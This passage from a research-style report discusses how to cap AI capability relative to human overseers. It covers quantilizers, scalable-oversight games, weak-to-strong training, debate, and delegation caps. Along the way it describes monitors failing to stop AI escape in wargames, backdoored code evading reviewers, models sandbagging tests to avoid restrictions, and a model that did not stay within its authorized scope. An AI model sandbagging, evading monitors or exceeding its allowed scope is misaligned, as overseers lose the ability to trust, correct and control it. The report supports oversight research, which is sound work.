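It stays gentle only if she has a fair idea of *b*. If the proxy is twice as bad (*b* = 0.6), the peak falls to 0.42, at about *n* = 4, and the 43 samples that were ideal before gain her nothing. She can't learn *b* from the proxy's scores, because those keep going up. She needs some true verdicts, perhaps from an expensive outside expert, but if the agent is better than every expert, there may be nobody who can give them. The scoring model in the experiments was also a stand-in for a person, and it could not reveal errors that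 it shared with its proxies.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes, and found that the larger one gained less from the search but didn't suffer more from too much of it. Throttling a model's size may therefore do nothing to reduce the harm from excessive search.

More recent work suggests that search may not need a ceiling. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* can do as well as any method, but only under strict conditions on *coverage*, which is roughly how likely the model is to produce good answers. They also proved that when *n* is large, errors in the score lead best-of-*n* to choose worse answers. They then designed a different selection rule that limits how far a high score can move the choice away from the model's ordinary answers. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples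 grows, so *n* no longer needs a ceiling. Someone must still decide how strongly to limit the score's influence, and that again depends on how bad the score is.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) takes limited search further and supplies a guarantee that needs no estimate of *b*. It starts from a *base distribution*, a source of proposals that are reasonably safe on average, such as ordinary heating engineers' plans. The system ranks these by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the base distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates an ordinary engineer. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, which always picks the highest-scoring plan.

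Keeping only a fraction *q* of the proposals and picking among them at random makes each surviving proposal 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out the rest. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it was under the base distribution.

Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would rot the bakery roof, and that these plans score very well. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks one of them at most once in 1,000 times, whereas a maximizer may pick one every time. The bound covers every kind of harm, including those the overseer has never thought of, so she doesn't have to know that roofs can rot. This addresses failures in which an agent exploits whatever its instructions left out.

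The same factor also limits good surprises. A brilliant plan that an ordinary engineer would produce once in a million tries turns up at most once in 100,000 tries with *q* = 0.1. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one ordinary plan in twenty does damage, every plan chosen with *q* = 0.05 could do damage.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Harms that each come from a single decision just add up, but some harms need a particular sequence of steps, each harmless by itself. If the system makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a given sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as before. If it chooses a whole ten-step plan at once, the factor is at most 10.

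Best-of-*n* has a bound of the same kind. The density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds *n*, so the expected harm is at most *n* times that of an ordinary answer. At *n* = 43, this bound is reassuring for rare catastrophes but barely limits common faults, which is how true reward can fall in the experiments while the bound holds.

### Capability has no single dial

David's proposal assumed a metric of intelligence on which a limit could be set, but a commenter in the discussion of *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015) denied that one exists. On this view, the idea of human-level AGI is misleading, because an AI of medium power will be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Language models have turned out this way. If an AI's *average* ability equals a person's, some of its abilities are probably well above that, and these might include persuasion or computer hacking. To protect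 the overseer, a limit therefore has to apply to each dangerous ability separately.

Readers of *Superintelligence 13* disagreed about whether an AI is easier to limit with many separate dials or a single one. One thought that many dials make it easier to find the right setting, and proposed a blacklist of subjects, including weapons, genetics and programming languages, from which a monitoring system would shield the AI. Another objected that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so an AI with no access to its own code might still build a stronger intelligence in its working memory. A third compared the problem to the effects of drugs on the human mind. He said that stimulants improve the mind unevenly, with unwanted effects on appetite and mood, while a tranquilizer slows all of it because every part relies on the same kind of nerve signal. He suggested running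 an AI on one slow internal communication channel, so that turning down that channel would slow the whole system.

Limiting each skill separately is worth the trouble when only one skill is dangerous, as with the vizier. But the developer has to know which skill that is. If the dangerous skill is persuasion and the developer removes only what the agent knows about biology, the agent will seem throttled but still be dangerous.

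Limiting computing power could restrict every ability at once, since they all run on the same chips, but the limit might have to be very low. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* asks whether any computer is small and slow enough that people could feel safe running an arbitrary program on it. Finite memory makes some otherwise unprovable things provable, but proving that an AGI is too stupid to escape is tricky, according to the essay. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* reports separate estimates by its author, by Yudkowsky and by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes that a high-end personal computer, or something less, could probably run an AGI. If they are right, a limit low enough to rule out every dangerous program would rule out computers that people already have at home.

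These are guesses about programs nobody has written. They also set a stricter standard than most overseers need. A worldwide limit on hardware has to account for the most capable program anyone might find, but a company that throttles its own model knows roughly which program will run and can test it at each level of computing power.

### The useful abilities may be the dangerous ones

Even if overseers could set every limit precisely, the level of capability that makes an agent useful might be above the level that makes it dangerous. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues this with an example they say they heard from senior people in AI. Someone builds an AI with great rhetorical skill to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI, and lets it only talk, with no robots or laboratory.

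To persuade politicians who have good reason to be wary of it, the AI would have to predict many possible reactions and steer towards one that is hard to reach. According to the supplement, anything that can do this can think the thoughts humans think, and could use the same machinery to notice that it would be better off outside its operators' control, just as a system trained to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. If ordinary arguments would convince the politicians, people can make them today without the AI.

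The obvious counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists find it extremely useful, and it can't argue with anyone. In response to such cases, the supplement notes that Deep Blue had little effect on the economy when it surpassed people at chess in the 1990s, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect a large economic change. It attributes the difference to ChatGPT's generality. It also reports finding no narrow system that would stop somebody else from building a dangerous system.

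That is a very demanding test of usefulness. A hospital that wants protein structures, or a bakery that wants a smaller gas bill, doesn't need an agent that can save the world. The objection is strong for open-ended research and for tasks that require a detailed model of people, such as persuasion and negotiation, but weak for a task that a system can learn from its own narrow data. The problem for throttling is that developers mostly sell general systems, for the reason the supplement gives.

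### Many weak agents

Limiting each agent's capability does not limit what many agents can do together. One reader of *My Bayesian Enlightenment* warned that enough human-level AIs could cause the same kind of trouble as a hostile society. He argued that a large community of like-minded AIs would not have to fake normality to work together, as a human psychopath does to work with others. He also doubted that anyone would build a human-level AI commercially unless it were cheaper to run than a person, which would give the AIs an advantage in any conflict.

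Digital minds are well suited to this. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, lists several of their advantages: people can duplicate them at will, copies may share goals, and some kinds could share memories. Trazzi and Yampolskiy use Bostrom's term for the result, "collective superintelligence", but their limits apply to a single machine.

Best-of-*n* builds a stronger agent out of *n* attempts by the same weak one. If an agent solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts, a hundred independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This works only when something can recognize the success, as when a password opens a file or a program passes its tests. If no single attempt ever solves the problem, more copies help only if they can divide the work into parts.

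David answered that he had one AI in mind, built for research by a single group. More generally, an overseer can apply the ceiling to the whole collection of agents by counting every copy against the same budget of computing power and limiting what the copies may tell one another. That seems workable inside one company, but it is much harder once a model's files are public and anyone can start another copy.

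### Weak models and models that refuse

A developer can make an AI safer to release by making it less able to do something or by making it decline to do it. The two may look alike from outside. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recall Turing's point that a machine trying to pass as human would get some sums wrong on purpose, and video-game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to give the player time to react. These enemies can still aim perfectly whenever the designers want them to. In this report's terms, a strong model that refuses to write malware is restricted but still as capable as before.

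If someone tricks a restricted model into answering, or steals it and trains the refusals away, they get everything the model can do. They get less from a throttled model because it can do less, so it matters whether a developer can remove one skill and keep the rest.

The clearest evidence that this is possible comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that bear on biological weapons. The models lacked much of that knowledge and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated tasks. They resisted attempts to restore it through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text. But the models could still use the information when the researchers supplied it in the request. The filter had throttled their knowledge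 without affecting their ability to reason about what they were told, much as Bostrom had feared of information limits. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of what was missing.

Developers can also limit capability more crudely, by not releasing a model. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol. Withholding Astra caps the capability available to customers, who can't delegate anything to it, but doesn't narrow the gap between Astra and the employees who test it. The stated fault was also in the model's conduct, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI judged Astra too capable for its overseers. OpenAI might well have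 released an equally capable model that stayed within its scope.

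## How large a capability gap oversight can bear

A ceiling set relative to the overseer needs a number. The bakery's ceiling was three points above the owner, but nothing real lay behind either the three or the scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes with the gap. (*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods that help weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems.)

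### Oversight as a game

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game with one winner, in which the agent ("Houdini") tries to get something past the overseer (the "Guard"). Language models of different strengths played each other in both roles. Each model got two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as agent, because a model can be good at catching others but bad at evading them.

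The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. An overseer rated *G* beats an agent rated *H* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 91% when she is 400 points ahead, and about 9% when she is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected the graph of game rating against general capability to have three parts. Below some level *g*₁ it is flat, because a player who can't follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly cleverer. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂ it rises in a straight line, whose slope is the game rating gained per point of general capability. Above *g*₂ it is flat again, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect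 players always draw however intelligent they are.

They tested this shape on a simple version of Nim. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 16 can always win, because every reply leaves 21 within reach. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The ratings showed both plateaus and the slope between them, and the upper plateau started where models had discovered the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve, possibly because Arena voters reward pleasing answers as well as intelligent ones.

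An overseer doesn't need to cap the agent's capability if she can reach the upper plateau of their contest, where further capability gives the agent no advantage. But few real tasks are as simple as counting to 21, and the forecasts for the four oversight games assume that no upper plateau exists.

### Four games

| Game | What it tests | Ratings as general capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
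|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Whether a group can find a hidden adversary by discussion and voting | Both rise, the overseers' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Whether a judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Whether a reviewer notices hidden behavior in a program | Both rise, the agent's faster | 10.0% |
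| Wargames | Whether a monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-played story told by a third model | The monitor's rises, the agent's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so a judge who is right 51.7% of the time has learned almost nothing from the debate. Debate still looks by far the safest of the four games because an overseer who acts at random in the other three almost never wins.

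These percentages are all estimates for a 400-point gap, extrapolated from fitted lines. The models' Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap tested was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest agents didn't clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, which makes 10% at 400 points look like a long extrapolation. The models also played adversaries only because a prompt told them to, and Engels and colleagues note that training them to behave adversarially would be more realistic. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025. The strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since.

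The slopes are more useful than the percentages because they show that the safe gap can depend on how capable the overseer already is. In an invented game, an overseer of capability *h* has the rating 600 + *h*, and an agent of capability *k* has the rating 2*k*. The agent's rating rises faster, as in Backdoor Code. To win 91% of the time, the overseer needs a lead of 400 rating points, so the agent can be at most 100 − *h*/2 points more capable than she is. The safe gap is 100 when *h* = 0, 50 when *h* = 100, and zero when *h* = 200. If the overseer's rating rises faster, as in Debate and Wargames, the safe gap grows as she improves. A fixed rule such as "never more than 100 points ahead" would therefore be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others.

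### A chain of overseers

If a large gap is unsafe, overseers might divide it into smaller ones. In *nested oversight*, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next one.

Suppose the final agent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of game rating in either role. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point rating lead over an agent of the same general capability. If *n* equal steps cover the gap, each overseer faces an agent that is 800/*n* points more capable, so her lead in the game is 400 − 800/*n*. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so if the steps are independent, its chance of success is that of one step raised to the power *n*.

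| Steps | Gap at each step | Overseer's lead in the game | Chance for each step | Chance for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 350 | 88% | 13% |

The chain is most likely to succeed with four steps. This overseer loses one game in eleven even to an agent no more capable than herself, so no step can have more than a 91% chance of success, however small it is. Going from four steps to eight raises each step's chance of success by only nine percentage points but doubles the number of steps that can fail. With enough steps, at least one is almost certain to fail.

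Without the built-in advantage, splitting the gap into nested steps lowers the overseer's chance of success. An overseer who wins half the time against an agent of her own capability has about a 1.0% chance of crossing an 800-point gap in one step and 0.8% in two. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in that case, and their calculations suggest the same whenever the game favors the agent.

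The best chain in the example still fails two times in three, and a real overseer would probably have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate how quickly the risk adds up over repeated rounds when any single failure is permanent. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of no failures drops to one half after 69 rounds.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and dependence could help or hurt. If every step relied on the same test for dishonesty, so that either all the steps succeeded or all of them failed, four steps would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. The smallest steps would then be best, with a chance of success approaching 91%. If instead each newly trusted system had picked up some of its overseer's mistakes, the overseer's lead might shrink by 50 points with each step. Three steps would then be best, succeeding 23% of the time, while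 eight would succeed only 3% of the time. The best number of steps for a real chain is unknown because nobody has measured the dependence.

The calculation also assumes that if an overseer wins the game against an agent, that agent is fit to oversee the next one. But a reviewer who protects herself from a program by finding a hidden fault in it gains no reason to trust whoever wrote it.

### Keeping the overseer ahead

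Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* tries to avoid the gap by making the overseer more capable. A person who faces a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together can do more than one assistant alone. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the team's answers directly, the person works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. The assistant in training always learns from a team more capable than itself. Because amplification makes the overseer more capable, it also raises any limit that throttling sets relative to the overseer's capability.

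William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that Christiano claims only that the method should produce an agent about as capable as some known machine-learning algorithm without the method's safeguards. Christiano doesn't claim that the agent will never do anything catastrophic or that it can safely design its own successors.

One doubt is whether hard work divides into small enough pieces. Saunders asks whether a group could solve a textbook math problem if nobody knew the subject and each member had 15 minutes. The other doubt is whether the system would be secure. Some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn one copy of the overseer against the system. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting such an input, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy in a team of a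 thousand will. That copy could then pass the input on to the others. This is the harmful kind of dependence again, since one failure makes others more likely.

Christiano proposed limiting each copy to a small set of possible inputs. He speculated that 10⁸ different inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably would not. The smaller number corresponds to about ten words of ordinary English. With so few inputs, developers can check that none of them corrupts the overseer, but the limit also excludes knowledge that people can use only when they see a whole task. For example, a translator does worse when shown only a few words at a time. Saunders wrote that he had become more nervous about the approach after understanding this.

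A related scheme, *recursive reward modeling*, also raises the overseer's capability in stages. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, developers train models to predict people's preferences, and increasingly capable versions of these models help train increasingly capable systems.

### Weak teachers

Engels and colleagues calculated their chains from single games and never ran one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already tried something close to a real chain. Working at OpenAI, they trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with the same large model trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

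(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

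| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher | Effect of intermediate teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rose | Slight gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% at some small gaps | Share fell | Clear gain |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Share stayed low | No gain |

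The student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, which is surprising because training rewarded them for copying those teachers. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model has already learned much of what the task requires, so the teacher only has to bring it out.

The last column shows a test of nesting, in which Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the strongest student, each teaching the next. This helped in chess, where large gaps did the most damage, but not in predicting people's preferences, which is much closer to an overseer's job.

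Rewarding the student during training for trusting its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed improved results on the language benchmarks. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this amounts to letting the agent overrule its overseer, which is sensible when the agent only knows more but dangerous when it may have different goals. None of these students was trying to deceive anyone, so the experiments measure how well a student learns despite its teacher's honest mistakes.

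In the 2023 experiments, students far ahead of their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training examples once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually wiped out the student's gain, even across a large gap. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a similar limit in theory, where the student improves early and then plateaus at a level that depends on how noisy the teacher is. Limiting how much the agent learns from a poor overseer could therefore matter as much as limiting its size.

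A change of domain can reduce a model's accuracy more than a weak teacher does. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict preferences in one domain and tested them in another. Changing the domain lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average, even with correct labels. Using weak labels lowered it by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 follow-up by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

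That doesn't mean a weak overseer can teach a stronger system nearly everything it could learn, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers. An overseer who can't judge the work has no such score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on the coding data. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

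### Weak judges

Many overseers only have to accept or reject an answer, rather than supply training labels as a weak teacher does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of helping such overseers. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a strong Google model. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. They answered questions from nine tasks, choosing between two possible answers each time.

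Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. When everyone had the same information, the only clear gain came at an intermediate capability gap. The weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with debate than alone. Of the two judges in between, one gained somewhat and the other showed no clear gain.

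Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants that defended the answer they believed. These consultants picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges were about as likely to believe them when they were wrong as when they were right. With debate, judges caught many more of those errors but also rejected more correct answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticizing it. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in three of the five pairs. In the other two, the judges checked far less once a critic was involved, and debate had no effect. A single independent critique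 gave most of the benefit, so this kind of help takes fairly little compute.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced debate with a procedure in which the stronger models work through their disagreement until they agree. The weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. A very weak overseer may find an agreed answer easier to check than clever opposing arguments, but she loses the protection of two opponents looking for each other's mistakes. If the models share a bias, they may agree on the wrong answer.

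Whether oversight works therefore depends on more than the size of the capability gap. A helper has little to offer unless it is more capable than the judge, but the judge must still be capable enough to use its help.

### From models to people

Nearly all of these overseers were language models standing in for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and language models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and the human judges included people with no expertise in those subjects. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject.

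The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the model judges that the researchers hadn't given a starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. Even after the debate, people chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time.

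Even so, the same procedure helped people and had mixed effects on models, so we can't assume that a result from model judges applies to people. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons to expect their results to look too favorable. Future systems will have learned a lot about how people behave, which may make people's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Today's models were also trained on large amounts of competent human work, so a weak teacher only has to bring out abilities demonstrated in the training text, but that text won't demonstrate superhuman abilities.

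Capability may not be the right thing to measure. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found no detectable link between the capability of nine model monitors and how much of the available evidence they missed. Telling the monitors what to check closed 61% of the shortfall.

The experiments in which models oversee other models are good evidence against some simple ideas, such as that smaller steps are always safer or that one fixed gap suits every task. They don't establish a numerical ceiling for human overseers, because none of them puts people and AI systems on a common scale. An overseer who wants a number would have to measure it in her own work, by having someone plant known faults in proposals from increasingly capable agents and counting how many she catches, although this would still miss faults that nobody yet knows how to plant.

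She would also have to test herself at the volume she will face. A person who can check one program carefully may not be able to check ten thousand a day, even if none is harder than the first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production.

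## Limiting what a better-informed agent may do

An overseer who can't check an agent's proposals can still decide in advance which ones to allow. The economist Bengt Holmström formalized this problem in 1977. In his model, the agent knows something the overseer can't see, and the overseer can't use payment to change the agent's aims. The overseer can only fix a set of permitted choices and let the agent choose freely from it.

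*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for leaving out payment, even though most people who delegate work pay for it. The rules of some institutions forbid such payments, and it is hard to write an enforceable contract about how much somebody has learned.

### The best cap

Suppose the bakery's boiler needs work once a year, costing anything from nothing to £1,000. Let *t* be the right amount to spend, in thousands of pounds. The engineer can tell what *t* is, but the owner knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She can see the amount he spends, *a*. Spending too little leaves faults and spending too much wastes money, so her loss is (*a* − *t*)², which makes an error of £200 four times as bad as an error of £100. The engineer earns a margin on parts, so he aims at *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. If *b* = 0.25, he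 always wants to spend £250 too much.

If she ignores him and picks an amount herself, her best choice is £500. Her expected loss is then the average of (0.5 − *t*)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets him spend freely, he is always wrong by exactly *b*, so she loses *b*² = 0.0625, which is less than she expects to lose by choosing the amount herself.

Now she sets a cap *c*. When *t* is below *c* − *b*, the engineer wants less than the cap, so it makes no difference and she loses *b*². When *t* is above *c* − *b*, he wants more than the cap, spends exactly *c*, and she loses (*c* − *t*)². Averaging over all values of *t* gives an expected loss of

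*L(c)* = *cb*² − (2/3)*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³/3.

The slope of this curve is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. At that cap, her expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. For *b* = 0.25, the best cap is £750 and her expected loss is about 0.042, half of what it would be if she acted alone.

Raising a cap helps in years when the boiler needs more than *c*, because the engineer is spending too little. It hurts when the right amount is between *c* − *b* and *c*, because he is already spending too much. At £750, each case happens in a quarter of years and the errors are the same size, so she gains nothing by raising or lowering the cap.

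*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the best cap in a way that also works when some values of *t* are more likely than others. The best cap is the amount the overseer would choose if she knew only that the agent wanted at least that much. The engineer wants at least £750 whenever the boiler needs at least £500, and in those years it needs £750 on average, so the best cap is £750.

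The cap forbids some right actions in order to prevent more harmful wrong ones. In a year when £900 is the right amount, the cap stops the engineer at £750, but without it he would spend £1,150, which is a larger error. If the owner has judged him correctly, she never does worse with this cap than with no cap, whatever the boiler needs. With an honest engineer, her loss would be zero without the cap and about 0.005 with it.

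| Bias *b* | Loss with no cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Without a cap, the engineer is worse than useless once his bias exceeds about 0.29. The best cap keeps him worth consulting until his bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is £500 and he always wants to spend at least that much, so he spends £500 every year regardless of what he knows. The cap helps little when the bias is small, removing only 13% of the overseer's loss at *b* = 0.1.

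### Ranges and gaps

The owner's permitted set is an *interval*, an unbroken range of actions, but she could instead permit a set with gaps. If she forbids spending between £400 and £600, an engineer who wants to spend £450 spends £400, and one who wants to spend £550 spends £600. If all values of *t* are equally likely, the gap raises his spending as often as it lowers it, so it leaves his average excess unchanged and adds new errors.

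A gap can help if low values of *t* are much more common than high ones, because it then pushes him down more often than up. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao give a condition under which no gap is worth having: *f*′/*f* > −1/*b* for every *t*, where *f(t)* is the probability density of *t*. With *b* = 0.25, the density must never fall faster than about 4% for each extra £10. The condition is easier to meet when the agent is less biased.

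In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) allowed the bias to vary with what the agent knows. One of their applications is a regulator who faces a monopolist with private information. They identified the conditions under which an interval is the best permitted set, and showed that these hold if the agent's aims are close enough to the overseer's. But if the bias changes steeply with *t*, the overseer may do best to offer only two actions, according to an earlier result that Ball and Gao cite.

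*The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) extended the conditions under which an interval is best to more general preferences, and applied them to trade agreements between governments with private information. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) used the same theory to study American legislation on tariff negotiations since 1934, and again derived conditions under which a cap is best.

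These results are encouraging for an overseer with limited abilities, because a cap is about the simplest rule she could write. If the agent is close to aligned, a more elaborate rule would do no better. Complicated permitted sets are worth considering mainly when the agent's bias is large or varies a lot from case to case, but an overseer is unlikely to know such a bias well enough to design the set.

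### When the agent has to find out first

So far, we have assumed that the engineer knows what the boiler needs without inspecting it. If he has to inspect it to find out, the permitted set also affects whether he bothers. For example, if he may spend only £500 whatever he finds, he has no reason to inspect it.

Ball and Gao study an agent whose effort determines his chance of learning *t*. When his bias is small, the best permitted set has a cap and a gap around the action he would choose if he knew nothing. Suppose *b* = 0.1. An engineer who hasn't inspected the boiler wants to spend £600, which is the average need plus £100. The owner forbids any amount between £500 and £710. If the engineer doesn't inspect, he has to settle for £500, which raises his expected loss by 0.01. If he does inspect, the gap affects him in only about a fifth of years and raises his expected loss by less than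 0.001, so the gap gives him more to gain from inspecting.

The owner also benefits from this gap when the engineer doesn't look, because he then picks £500, which she would have chosen herself. With an unbiased engineer, she could punish him for not looking only by forbidding her own preferred amount. For this reason, Ball and Gao find that the overseer prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the effort needed to learn *t* falls within a certain range. In their model, the best set of permitted actions can include one very high action that both sides consider too high in every case. The agent picks it only when *t* is so high that the ordinary cap would be worse, and having it available makes *t* more worth knowing.

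Ilinov and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agents who want the same thing as the overseer but start with different beliefs. In their simplest example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, one of which is right. The minister can work to find out which, and a correct choice is worth 1 to each of them. A minister who is 90% sure gains at most 0.1 from learning the answer, while one who is undecided gains 0.5. In the full model, where the minister also chooses what to investigate, the president does best with someone who leans the same way as she does but less strongly. Choosing the right agent is typically better than restricting the agent's options.

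Both results hold only if investigating takes effort that the agent would rather avoid. They matter less if the overseer can see whether the agent has investigated, because she can then require it to.

### An agent that can hide its ability

The owner knew the engineer's capabilities and bias, but people who deploy an AI system may know neither of these things about it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), extends the theory of delegation to this case.

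Bergemann and colleagues' central assumption is that an agent can fail on purpose at a problem it is able to solve, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but can't solve a problem that is beyond its ability. They cite experiments in which language models deliberately did worse on a test after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of their knowledge. They add that a similar pattern can appear without any planning by the system. If developers retrain or withdraw every system they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain may be those that misbehave only where nobody is looking.

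In their example, an agent of capability *k* can take any action from the bottom of the scale up to *k*. Its bias depends on its capability in a way the overseer knows, but she doesn't know *k* itself. She gives the agent a test and lets the score determine its cap. Every agent knows *t* perfectly, so capability here means how far the agent can go. (For a given bias, throttling and restriction therefore have the same effect in this model. An agent that can't go beyond 0.75 behaves just like one that may not. Outside the model, a weaker agent would probably know less as well.)

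An overseer who knew everything would set the cap at 1 − *b*, as before, though an agent too weak to reach that point needs no cap. Whether she can use a test in place of that knowledge depends on how bias changes with capability.

Suppose two kinds of agent are equally likely, a weaker one with a capability of 0.8 and a stronger one with a capability of 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the losses follow from the formula for *L(c)*.

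| Which agent is more biased | Ideal caps (weaker, stronger) | Loss with full knowledge | Loss if the test score sets those caps | Loss with one cap of 0.71 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
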